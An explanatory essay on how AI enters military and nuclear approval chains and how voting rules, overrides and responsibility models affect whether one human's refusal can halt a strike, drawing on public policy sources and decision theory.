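# A Single Human Veto in AI-Assisted Military Approval Chains

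## What an approval chain is and who can stop it

An approval chain is a sequence of stages, human or automated, that an action must pass before anyone carries it out. Armed forces use these chains for decisions ranging from a single air strike to the launch of nuclear missiles. Sensors and analysts handle the early stages, commanders and lawyers handle the middle ones, and a crew at the end releases the bomb or launches the missiles. Software does a growing share of the early and middle work, so the person who must approve the action often sees material that a machine has already sorted and ranked.

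Many approval chains include a *formal veto*, a rule under which one named person's refusal stops the action. An *effective veto* also requires that this person have the information, time and willingness to use it, and that the stop order reach those who act. An officer who has an unquestioned right to refuse, but only ninety seconds to decide and one label on a screen to go on, has a formal veto but not an effective one.

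People usually try to fix an approval chain they doubt by adding to it, for example with a second sensor or a second officer. Engineers call this *redundancy*, which means having more than one component or person do the same job so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. Whether redundancy helps one person halt an action depends on what the added person is allowed to do and on which of two errors is the greater concern. A *missed stop* occurs when nobody halts an action that should have been halted, and a *false stop* occurs when someone halts an action that should have gone ahead. Adding a person who can refuse should make missed stops rarer and false stops more common. Adding a person who can approve in another's place has the opposite effect.

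### One warning through six stages

Public sources describe in particular detail the American chain for answering a nuclear missile attack. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it from the first satellite reading to the launch crews. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, gives a shorter account that agrees on the main points. The early work falls to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning organisation in Colorado, and to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the US nuclear mission.

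| Stage | What comes in | Who or what decides | What goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared readings of a rocket engine's heat | Satellites and ground processing, with preset thresholds | A launch report to NORAD, Strategic Command and the Pentagon |
| Classification | The launch report, then radar tracks | Early-warning teams and their commanders | A level of confidence that an attack is under way |
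| Recommendation | That assessment, plus a book of prepared strike plans | Most likely the head of Strategic Command | A briefing on the president's options |
| Review | The options and the state of the crisis | Senior officers and officials in an emergency conference | Advice, which the president may ignore |
| Authorisation | The options and the advice | The president alone | An order, which the Pentagon's command centre turns into a short coded message |
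| Execution | The coded message | Launch crews, who check that it is authentic | Missiles in flight |

All of this has to happen within a missile's flight time, which is about 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from a submarine near the US coast. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the mechanical and administrative steps leave the president less than ten minutes. According to Knight-Boyle, the Pentagon can send the order within about a minute, and land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive it. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

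Time pressure explains why the review stage is so limited. Most of the legal review happens months or years earlier, when lawyers vet the prepared options against the law of armed conflict. If the president asks for a new option during a crisis, lawyers and planners review it too, but faster. Any of the president's advisers may be unreachable during the conference, and the president need not consult those who are on the line.

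An approval chain can stop at any stage, though few of these stops look like a veto. An analyst who attributes an infrared flash to something harmless ends the matter without refusing a request. To make that early judgement more reliable, the US warning system uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls this "dual phenomenology". The aim is an *independent check*, one whose errors do not become more likely when the other checks err. This is meant to guard against *common-cause failure*, in which several checks fail at once because they share a source, a design or an assumption.

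Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. It is less clear how strictly that rule applies at the top of the chain. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Knight-Boyle adds that ground radars would detect an intercontinental missile only about ten minutes after launch, and that a president under pressure may decide before the radars detect anything.

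### Where AI enters

A conventional strike passes through the same six stages, but with different people, and AI is already used in the early stages. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance data and speed up the targeting that follows, as Hays recounts. Two other programmes focus on the links between stages. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control is meant to connect sensors, command posts and weapons across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, using AI to combine the data. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses AI to shorten the time between sensor and shooter.

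*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that, at the recommendation stage, Israel's military has used a system called Gospel to turn battlefield data into tactical recommendations. Such recommendations can include *target nomination*, which means proposing a particular building, vehicle or person to strike. A human may still accept or reject every nomination, but software has already chosen which ones that human considers.

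The oldest uses of automation in nuclear command are in detection. Early-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result. Sensor fusion is newer. Mishra and Reiner describe a NORAD tool called Pathfinder that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Operators previously had to work with separate systems. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to do more of this merging, in the hope of reducing false alarms. It may well do so, but a single program that merges the radar and infrared feeds is also a component that both share, which is what the two-sensor rule was meant to avoid.

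Further along the chain, command centres already have software that lays out options and their consequences for leaders who are short of time. The plan is for AI to generate and re-rank strike options continuously as intelligence arrives. In remarks quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command in 2025, said he would like to answer a president's request for a plan in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

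In the same article, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to pick the fastest and safest route for a message from the decision-maker to "the shooter". An order to stop also needs a route. Hays considers a checking role for AI at the very end, where it might help authenticate orders and spot anomalies before a weapon is armed. He also sees a risk, because the electronic locks on US warheads slow things down on purpose and software tuned for speed could reduce that delay.

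Specialists disagree about how much of this has reached nuclear command itself. In September 2025, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. This view carries some weight because Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues had judged it highly likely that integration was under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were working with US nuclear weapons laboratories. Those partnerships are weak evidence because they concern research and risk evaluation and reveal little about the software in a warning centre. Strategic Command's March 2025 statement to the Senate, which referred to "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", is harder to dismiss.

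Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner include rule-based launch detection, which Shanahan perhaps did not have in mind. Shanahan does regard indirect integration as "all but certain", with output from intelligence tools and conventional systems feeding into nuclear decisions. The worry is that leaders may not know AI has shaped the information they are given, and that under stress they will show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence. This is the worst arrangement for a would-be objector, who cannot discount AI output without knowing it is there.

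### Silence and objection

An approval chain can halt because a required approval never arrives or because someone objects to an action that would otherwise go ahead. If no one responds, an action that requires approval stops, while an action that only an objection can stop goes ahead.

Two stock phrases about human control reflect this difference. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person approves, and *on the loop* when the system acts unless a person intervenes. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, traces the American version of this distinction to a Defense Department definition of 2012. If the operator faints or the line goes dead, a system with a human in the loop does not act, and the worst result is a false stop, while a system with a human on the loop goes ahead, and the worst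 result is a missed stop. The officers in the TWZ article, as its reporter summarised them, wanted humans "in or at least on the loop", which matters a good deal because the two arrangements have opposite outcomes when the operator does not respond.

The National Security Archive describes "Positive Control", a system for American nuclear-armed bombers that President Eisenhower approved in 1958. Commanders could send the bombers towards the Soviet Union, and the crews would circle at "failsafe" points until they were ordered to attack or turn back. Launching the bombers did not by itself authorise an attack, so silence was enough to stop one. Once a bomber has its attack order, though, calling it back takes an active objection that arrives in time and that the crew believes. A missile cannot be called back once it is in flight.

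Each kind of stop can also be defeated in its own way. Someone else can supply a missing approval. An objection can be defeated by an *override*, a rule or practice that lets others proceed despite one person's refusal. US missile crews are exposed to both. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about the crews' procedures, explains that a launch takes votes from two separate crews, so that no single crew can go rogue. It adds that several launch centres together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch.

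Another weakness of stopping by silence is that it gives no reason. A crew that withholds its vote because it doubts the order may look the same from the next bunker as a crew whose equipment has broken. When someone objects, other people at least know that somebody thinks something is wrong.

### Who can refuse in US nuclear command

The Department of Defense, in its instruction on weapon safety, calls the president "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons". According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement to order their use, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's chief military adviser, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command for a launch.

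As defined above, the president holds the only formal veto, and it is a stop by silence, because no authorised launch takes place without a presidential order. Everyone below the president has a weaker check. Members of the armed forces must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, including orders to use nuclear weapons, but it is hard for them to know which kind they have received. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the officers at the command centre that takes the president's call, and probably the head of Strategic Command, would know enough to judge. Once the order has gone out to the forces, the crews have effectively no context for it.

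Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, expects those senior officers to ask questions and bring in other officials if an order came unexpectedly. He cannot imagine them simply carrying out an illegal order, though he allowed that it was possible in theory. The Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Both are predictions about a situation that has never arisen, and both depend on there being time to talk, which there may not be in a surprise attack.

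Senior figures have twice tried to add themselves to the approval chain for nuclear orders. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order. In the last months of President Trump's first term, Milley asked officers to call him in the same circumstances. Both men sought an effective veto without having a formal one. As Knight-Boyle notes, subordinates had no obligation to follow either instruction.

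The two-person rule has a narrower purpose than a check of this kind, though people sometimes confuse the two. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) uses the rule to prevent anyone working alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon or doing something to it without authority. It requires each team member to know the safety rules for the task and to be able to detect a wrong act promptly. The second person watches whether the first is following procedure, and it is not the role of either to question whether the order was wise.

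In the Minuteman launch centre described in the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the two key switches were 12 feet apart, so one officer could not turn both. An officer who refuses can therefore block the crew's vote. But a squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two, and votes from two crews are enough to launch. Knight-Boyle points out that six officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch, provided the six make up three whole crews and the other two crews vote to launch.

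In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training as a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. After class he asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* He had assumed that some system of checks and balances must exist. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein puts the question a little more broadly, asking how an officer in a bunker could know that the order was legal, considered and sane.

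The Air Force pulled Hering out of missile training. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), he argued at a board of inquiry that an officer's oath covered only lawful orders, so he had to be able to tell whether an order was lawful. The Air Force held that this was beyond his need to know. Hering answered that he did have "a need to know, because I am a human being". He had been expecting promotion to lieutenant colonel when he asked his question, but after two years of appeals he had to leave the service, and he became a long-haul truck driver. Decades later, he told Slate that he would ask the question again. He also said, "I thought my actions were proper, but felt shame."

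Nuclear planners follow what Hays calls the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise. A crew that stops to debate an authentic order breaks the "always" part of the rule, and an enemy who expected such debates might find the deterrent less frightening. Under this rule, an action should go ahead if the president has authorised it, so every refusal of an authentic order counts as a false stop. Hering was worried about an authentic order that the president should not have given, which the crew's procedures don't cover. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes a similar divide in reform efforts. Past reforms aimed to prevent rogue commanders and mistakes lower in the chain, while today's proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike ordered by the president.

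### What governments have promised

By mid-2026, seven nuclear-armed states had made some public statement about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's survey, which collects the wording of these statements, does not include Israel or North Korea.

| State | Statement | What is to stay human |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the nuclear treaty review conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
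| United Kingdom | AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Joint paper with the US and UK, August 2022, noted again before the 2026 conference | Control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision |
| China | Joint statement with the US, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; "ultimate responsibility" |
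| Russia | Report to the 2026 review conference | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement, with strict oversight by the top leadership |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | "Meaningful human control" over decisions on use |

The 2022 joint promise by the United States, Britain and France is the widest, because it also covers the actions that inform a decision. Read strictly, it would cover sensor fusion and option ranking. The joint American and Chinese statement of 2024 covers only the decision itself, so a leader who approved whatever a machine recommended would satisfy it. Pakistan wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse "meaningful human control", while Russia opposes putting that phrase into international agreements because, it argues, the phrase has no clear legal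 definition. Whatever its motives, Russia is right that agreed definitions are lacking. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 version adds "in all cases" and drops the phrase about critical actions. It is unclear from the text whether this tightens or loosens the commitment.

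In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications. It also declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive human action is something like turning a key. Requiring one means that a person can still physically stop the process by not acting. However, Congress gave that person no right to refuse, and the requirement applies to carrying out a decision the President has already made.

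All seven statements concern whether a human decides, and several place that human at the top. None of them covers whether a subordinate who doubts the decision may halt it. The American promise also mentions ending nuclear use, but that decision belongs to the president too. Two officers who turn their keys on an order they have no right to question count as humans in the loop, and the seven statements require nothing more of them.

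## How the arrangement of approvals changes the force of one refusal

The effect of one officer's refusal depends on how many approvals a strike requires. When three officers review a proposed strike and all three must approve, one refusal stops it. If two approvals are enough, two officers must refuse to stop it. If one approval is enough, all three must refuse.

In this invented example, some proposed actions are bad, meaning that somebody ought to halt them, and the rest are good. Each officer refuses 60% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones. The officers also err independently, which is an optimistic assumption because people who look at the same faulty screen tend to make the same mistake. The rates were chosen to make the direction of each rule's effect easy to see.

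### Missed stops and false stops under three rules

If three officers must all approve an action, one refusal stops it. If two approvals are enough, stopping it takes at least two refusals. If one approval is enough, all three officers must refuse to stop it.

| Rule | Chance that the action stops | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | r | 60% | 5% |
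| All three must approve | 1 − (1 − r)³ | 93.6% | 14.3% |
| Two of three suffice | 3r²(1 − r) + r³ | 64.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one suffices | r³ | 21.6% | about 0.01% |

When all three officers must approve, only 6.4% of bad actions get through, because all three would have to approve by mistake. But a single mistaken refusal is enough to block a good action, and this happens to one in seven. When any one approval is enough, the rule blocks only one good action in 8,000, since all three officers would have to refuse it. It also lets through 78.4% of bad actions, far more than a single officer working alone would, because only one of the three has to approve by mistake.

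The two-of-three rule is a partial exception because both errors are rarer under it than with a lone officer. However, it still misses 35.2% of bad actions, more than five times as many as the all-must-approve rule.

The mathematician John von Neumann was interested in exactly this improvement. In lectures at the California Institute of Technology, published in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a dependable machine out of parts that sometimes fail. One answer was to feed the same information to three identical machines and accept whatever at least two of them reported. The part that counts the votes is a "majority organ". If each machine is wrong with probability η, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

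3η² − 2η³.

This gives 0.352 for η = 0.4, an officer's chance of passing a bad action, and 0.00725 for η = 0.05, the chance of refusing a good one. Both values match the two-of-three row of the table.

Majority voting reduces error only when η is below one half. Three officers who each caught 40% of bad actions would catch only 35.2% by majority vote. The majority organ can also fail. If it malfunctions with probability ε, the error becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³), which is never smaller than ε. Von Neumann calculated that organs failing 8% of the time leave a long chain of such votes with an error of about 10%, and that above one failure in six the output approaches pure chance. In an approval chain, the equivalent of the organ is whatever collects the answers and passes on the result, so a vote to stop a strike is only as reliable as that link, however many careful reviewers take part.

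Von Neumann wrote with approval that a majority organ, a component whose output matches most of its inputs, "suppresses a single incoming impulse as well as a single incoming non-impulse". This is the right design for a machine, where a lone odd signal is probably a fault. In an approval chain decided by majority vote, the same rule would override an officer who alone has noticed that the target is a hospital.

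Martin Landau of the City University of New York extended the idea of redundancy from machines to public bodies in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He gave the example of a pilot who landed an airliner safely despite rudder trouble because other features of the aircraft could make up for it. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) reprints a passage in which he argued that redundancy need only grow arithmetically for reliability to grow geometrically. Landau was writing against reformers who saw duplication as waste. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that an organisation stripped to its minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors.

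The example matches the arithmetic for missed stops. If all must approve, one officer misses 40% of bad actions, two miss 16%, and three miss 6.4%, but false stops rise from 5% to 9.75% and then to 14.3%. Landau's geometric gain applies to whichever error everyone must make at once, and adding officers increases the error that any one of them can make alone.

A space agency can launch a shuttle it should have held back, or hold back one fit to fly. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both errors and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, according to Astronomy magazine, engineers warned that cold might weaken the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets. NASA delayed for two hours to let ice melt, then launched at 36 degrees Fahrenheit. The seals failed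 and all seven astronauts died.

The engineers had given a warning, but a warning stops a launch only if someone with the power to refuse acts on it. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* reports that the investigators of both the Challenger disaster and the break-up of Columbia on re-entry in 2003 traced the technical failure to an organisational one. NASA could have reduced the risk of another such launch by giving more people the power to refuse, but they would also have grounded more shuttles that were fit to fly.

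### How many approvals to require

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging fallible decision-makers and shows when each works better. In a *hierarchy*, a project reaches the next level only if the level below approves it, so everyone must approve. In a *polyarchy*, the organisation accepts a project as soon as any member does. These are the all-must-approve rule and the any-one rule, applied to investment projects instead of strikes.

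Two years later, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which a project needs at least k approvals from n members. If each member approves with probability p, the chance that the committee approves is

h = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The three-officer figures are the cases with n = 3 and k equal to 3, 2 and 1. The formula has two consequences for a veto. Raising k makes approval less likely for good and bad projects alike. If k stays fixed while the committee grows, approval becomes more likely, again for both. Adding reviewers therefore makes a committee more permissive unless somebody also raises the number of approvals it needs. Sah and Stiglitz found that the best k rises with n, though by less than the number of members added.

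The best k also depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common bad actions are. Sah and Stiglitz combine these in one number, β. In the terms used here, β is the share of bad actions times the harm each would do, divided by the share of good actions times the benefit each would bring. Moving from two-of-three to all-must-approve prevents another 28.8% of bad actions and blocks another 13.5% of good ones. The change is therefore worthwhile when 0.288β is greater than 0.135, or when β is above about 0.47. The any-one rule is better than two-of-three only when β is below about 0.016. Once β passes about 13, even requiring all three approvals allows too much harm, and refusing everything is better.

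If one proposed action in ten is bad, requiring everyone to approve is the best rule when allowing a bad action does more than about four times as much harm as blocking a good one. If only one in a thousand is bad, the threshold rises to about 470 times. People who agree about the harm of a wrongful strike may still disagree about vetoes because they have different estimates of how often anyone orders one.

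The arrangement also affects speed. A hierarchy and a committee that needs unanimity accept the same projects, but the hierarchy stops reviewing at the first refusal. With the example's rates, three officers in sequence spend an average of 2.85 reviews on a good action when all must approve and 1.05 when any one can. An armed force that wants to act quickly on good targets will therefore tend to favor the any-one rule, even if nobody has decided to let more bad actions through. Under that rule, a bad action that the first of three officers refuses goes to the next, and there is a 64% chance that one of the other two will approve it.

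### What one refusal is worth

The totals above describe the whole group. For one operator who has refused a bad action, the question is whether the refusal holds.

| Rule | Formula | A refusal of a bad action halts it | A refusal of a good action halts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Two of three suffice | 1 − (1 − r)² | 84% | 9.75% |
| Any one suffices | r² | 36% | 0.25% |

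If two of three approvals suffice, the refusal holds when at least one colleague also refuses. If one approval suffices, it holds only if both colleagues also refuse. The best argument for a majority vote over an individual veto is that, under the two-of-three rule, a justified refusal is nearly nine times as likely to hold as a mistaken one (last column), whereas a veto gives both equal force.

If all officers must approve, one refusal always halts the action, however many stages the chain has. If any one approval is enough, the chance that a refusal of a bad action holds is rⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of officers and r is the chance that each of the others also refuses. With r at 60%, that chance is 60% with two officers, 36% with three, 21.6% with four and 13% with five. Anyone who proposes adding a second officer alongside a veto-holder should therefore explain whether that officer must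 also approve or may approve instead. A deputy who can sign when the first officer declines weakens the veto, even if the organisation chart shows the deputy as another layer of review.

A veto that always blocks an action may still seldom change the result. If all three people must approve, there is an 84% chance that at least one colleague would have refused the bad action anyway, so the operator's own refusal changes the result only 16% of the time. Under the two-of-three rule, it changes the result 48% of the time. An operator with a complete veto can therefore correctly reason that somebody else will probably catch the mistake. Experiments would be needed to show whether people become less careful for this reason.

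Real chains mix the rules. In the Minuteman squadron, votes from two of the five two-officer crews are enough to launch, so any officer can veto their own crew's vote but not the launch itself. At the example's rates, a crew refuses a bad order 84% of the time, and at least four of the five crews must refuse to stop the launch. The squadron then halts 81.7% of bad orders and 0.04% of good ones, which is better than the two-of-three rule on both counts, though it takes ten people. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on Sah and Stiglitz's question, likewise concludes that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually not the best available arrangements.

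Those squadron figures make the system look better than it is, however, because launch crews have almost no context for judging an order. Suppose they cannot tell a bad order from a good one, and each officer refuses either kind 5% of the time. One officer's refusal then halts the launch in about one in 290 cases, because other crews are far less likely to refuse too, even though the voting rule is unchanged.

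### Who could have stopped it

Researchers in computer science and logic study the same arrangements by looking at who had the power to prevent a given outcome, rather than by counting errors. They start from a principle stated by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in 1969, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt built cases in which the principle fails, but it is still commonly used.

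*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) follows earlier work in calling an agent *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if, at some point before it occurred, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what the others did. An arrangement allows *diffusion* if two or more agents can be responsible for the same outcome. Diffusion in this sense concerns who had the power to prevent an outcome, unlike the psychological tendency of the same name, in which people feel less responsible and do less when others share a duty. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) also studies the opposite of diffusion, the *responsibility gap*, in which a harmful outcome occurs that no single agent could have prevented.

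Jiang and Naumov illustrate formal diffusion with two factories on a river whose fish die only if both pollute. If both do, either could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. Their example of a gap, which Shi had discussed in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2024), is clemency for American death row prisoners. In many states a prisoner is spared only if a clemency board and the governor both support clemency. If both decline, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so by this definition neither is responsible for the execution.

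The factories follow the all-must-approve rule. Clemency follows the any-one rule, since either body alone can cause the execution. The table below shows the test applied to the three officers, who answer in turn and know the earlier decisions.

| Rule | How a bad action gets through | Who could have guaranteed a stop | Share of bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must approve | All three approve | All three | 6.4% |
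| Two of three suffice | The first two approve | Nobody | 16% |
| Two of three suffice | The first and third approve, the second refuses | The third | 9.6% |
| Two of three suffice | The first refuses, the other two approve | The second and third | 9.6% |
| Any one suffices | The first or second approves | Nobody | 64% |
| Any one suffices | The first two refuse, the third approves | The third | 14.4% |

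When all three officers must approve, all three are responsible for every missed stop. If any one approval is enough, most missed stops have no responsible officer, because only the last officer to answer can be responsible, and only after the other two have refused. The two-of-three rule can produce either fault, leaving more than one officer responsible or none, depending on the order of the answers.

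If the officers answered at the same moment instead, nobody could guarantee a stop under the two-of-three or any-one rules, and every missed stop would leave a responsibility gap. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, give the example of three agents who decide by secret majority vote whether to spare a cat. All three vote to kill it. None could have saved it alone, so none is counterfactually responsible, although most people would blame all three. The counterfactual test therefore misses part of what people mean by responsibility.

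The test also gives odd results for false stops. If every officer must approve and the first wrongly refuses a good action, that officer is not counterfactually responsible, because a later officer might have refused anyway. Mohsen and Naumov discuss a rival idea, "seeing to it" responsibility, that handles this case better. Under it, the responsible agent is the one whose act removed the last chance of a different outcome, which here is the officer who wrongly refused.

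### A single decider, or several people able to prevent harm

Naumov and Tao prove that formal diffusion is hard to avoid when agents act one after another and know everything done so far. Any such arrangement without diffusion must be an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that every path to a result includes a point where one agent can decide the matter either way. If it has only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

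Suppose an early officer and a later officer can each stop an action by refusing. If the action goes ahead, both are responsible, because both could have prevented it. The idea behind the proof is that removing this overlap means taking away the early officer's power to stop the action, so that this officer can at most influence who makes the final choice. In a military version, a duty officer might refer a strike to one of two commanders, who alone would decide.

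Naumov and Tao use American lawmaking to show how an override changes a veto. If Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since either could have made it law. Congress can secure either result, because it can reject a bill at the outset or override the president at the end. The model treats Congress as one agent, so it leaves out the two-thirds majority that an override requires, which in practice gives the president's veto most of its strength.

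In the American colonies, by contrast, the king or a governor could permanently block any bill. No one could pass a law alone, and several parties could have blocked any law that passed. This is the strongest kind of formal veto, though a veto can also lapse through disuse. Naumov and Tao note that the last English monarch to refuse a bill from the English Parliament was Queen Anne, in 1707.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making (2025)*, also by Naumov and Tao, reaches a matching result for responsibility gaps. When everyone has full information and the answer must be yes or no, the arrangements without gaps are exactly the elected dictatorships. The result no longer holds when there is a third possible answer, such as "maybe". One agent may then be able to block each outcome even though no one can force one. This matters for approval chains because "hold until we have another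 look" is often a possible reply to a strike request.

The American rule that the president alone decides on nuclear use leaves no doubt about who is responsible if everyone below carries out the order. But clear responsibility after a disaster doesn't ensure a good chance of preventing one. The rule worried Major Hering because nobody else can prevent a terrible order from taking effect.

Mohsen and Naumov say an arrangement provides *peer k-oversight* if, for every harmful outcome, at least k agents are responsible, meaning that each had a way to prevent it. Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, because a second can still prevent the harm. To withstand k rogue agents working together, an arrangement needs (k + 1)-oversight.

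By this standard, if the harm is a bad action going ahead, the all-must-approve rule provides three-oversight with three officers. The two-of-three and any-one rules provide none, because each allows at least one path to harm that no officer could be sure of stopping. A lone officer with a veto provides one-oversight, but adding a colleague who can approve the action if the first officer refuses reduces this to zero.

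Adding agents does not always add oversight. Mohsen and Naumov imagine six factories around three lakes. Four of the factories can dump waste in each lake, and a lake's fish die if all four do. If one AI agent directs all six factories, only that agent can prevent the harm. If three agents direct two factories each, two of them are responsible for any deaths. Two agents directing three factories each would also both be responsible, so the third agent adds no oversight. Each of the two could prevent any deaths by sending one load of waste to each lake. The other could then add at most two loads to any lake, making three, and it takes four to kill the fish.

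Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that k agents are enough to provide k-oversight wherever some division of control can provide it. In some processes, no division can. An earlier version of their example has three factories, and two loads are enough to kill the fish in a lake. No division of control gives the company two-oversight there. A military staff could run into the same limit if its procedure leaves only one point at which anyone can still prevent harm.

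Mohsen and Naumov also give an efficient method for finding a suitable division, but it requires a complete map of the choices in the decision process. Jiang and Naumov show that testing for gaps or diffusion is much harder when the arrangement is expressed as a compact set of logical rules. These results may give armed forces a practical reason to map their approval chains in full, including deputies and overrides, instead of relying on the written regulations.

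Pavel Naumov of the University of Southampton is an author of both the diffusion work and the oversight work, which treat the same feature as a defect and a safeguard respectively. When two people could each have stopped a strike, an investigator may struggle to say who is to blame, and each may have waited for the other. Yet if one of them was corrupt, asleep or deceived, the other could still have stopped it. The mathematics establishes only that both had the power. The case against diffusion also depends on a prediction that people with shared power tend not to use it, while the case for oversight depends on the assumption that at least one of them will.

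In the example, one careful officer working alone refuses 60% of bad actions. If three officers must all approve, they stop at least as many as long as each refuses at least 26%. The safeguard can therefore still work if each officer becomes much less careful. It is more likely to fail if they all trust the same wrong report, because the second and third officers would then rarely refuse an action the first had approved.

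### What the models leave out

The models assume that each officer's ability to judge does not depend on how the approvals are arranged. In Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 model, every member has the same error rates whatever the structure, and members pass on only a yes or a no. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that an organisation's structure may change how its members judge. In a real approval chain it very likely does, since the person who sees a target after two approvals knows that two people have already accepted it.

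Passing on only a yes or a no also leaves out the reason for a refusal. An officer who refuses because the coordinates match a hospital's has information that could change every other vote. The two-of-three rule, as modelled, counts this refusal the same as one from an officer who is merely uneasy. If the others learn the reason before they vote, the chance that a justified refusal holds could rise well above 84%, and the rule may work fairly well for lone objectors even though it seems to put them at a disadvantage.

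The responsibility models have a different limitation. Naumov and Tao's diffusion result assumes that every agent knows all earlier actions, and an agent counts as responsible if they had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome. An officer whose veto is formal but not effective still has such a strategy, and so counts as responsible. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* does consider imperfect information, where the match between gap-free arrangements and elected dictatorships no longer holds.

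The example also leaves out time. Three officers who review in sequence and share nine minutes have three minutes each, and each may judge worse than one officer with all nine. If so, the 60% would fall as the chain grew, even if everyone stayed attentive and kept a full veto.

### Why planners limit vetoes

The case against giving everyone a veto is that valid orders would be wrongly blocked, and it is strongest for nuclear weapons. Deterrence works only if an enemy expects the other side to carry out its orders. If each of the ten officers in a missile squadron had a veto over the whole launch and wrongly refused 5% of valid orders, the launch would fail 40% of the time. Under the existing rule, with the same error rate, it would fail 0.04% of the time. A crew killed or cut off by an attack also can't vote, so a rule requiring every crew's approval would let the enemy block the response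 by destroying one bunker.

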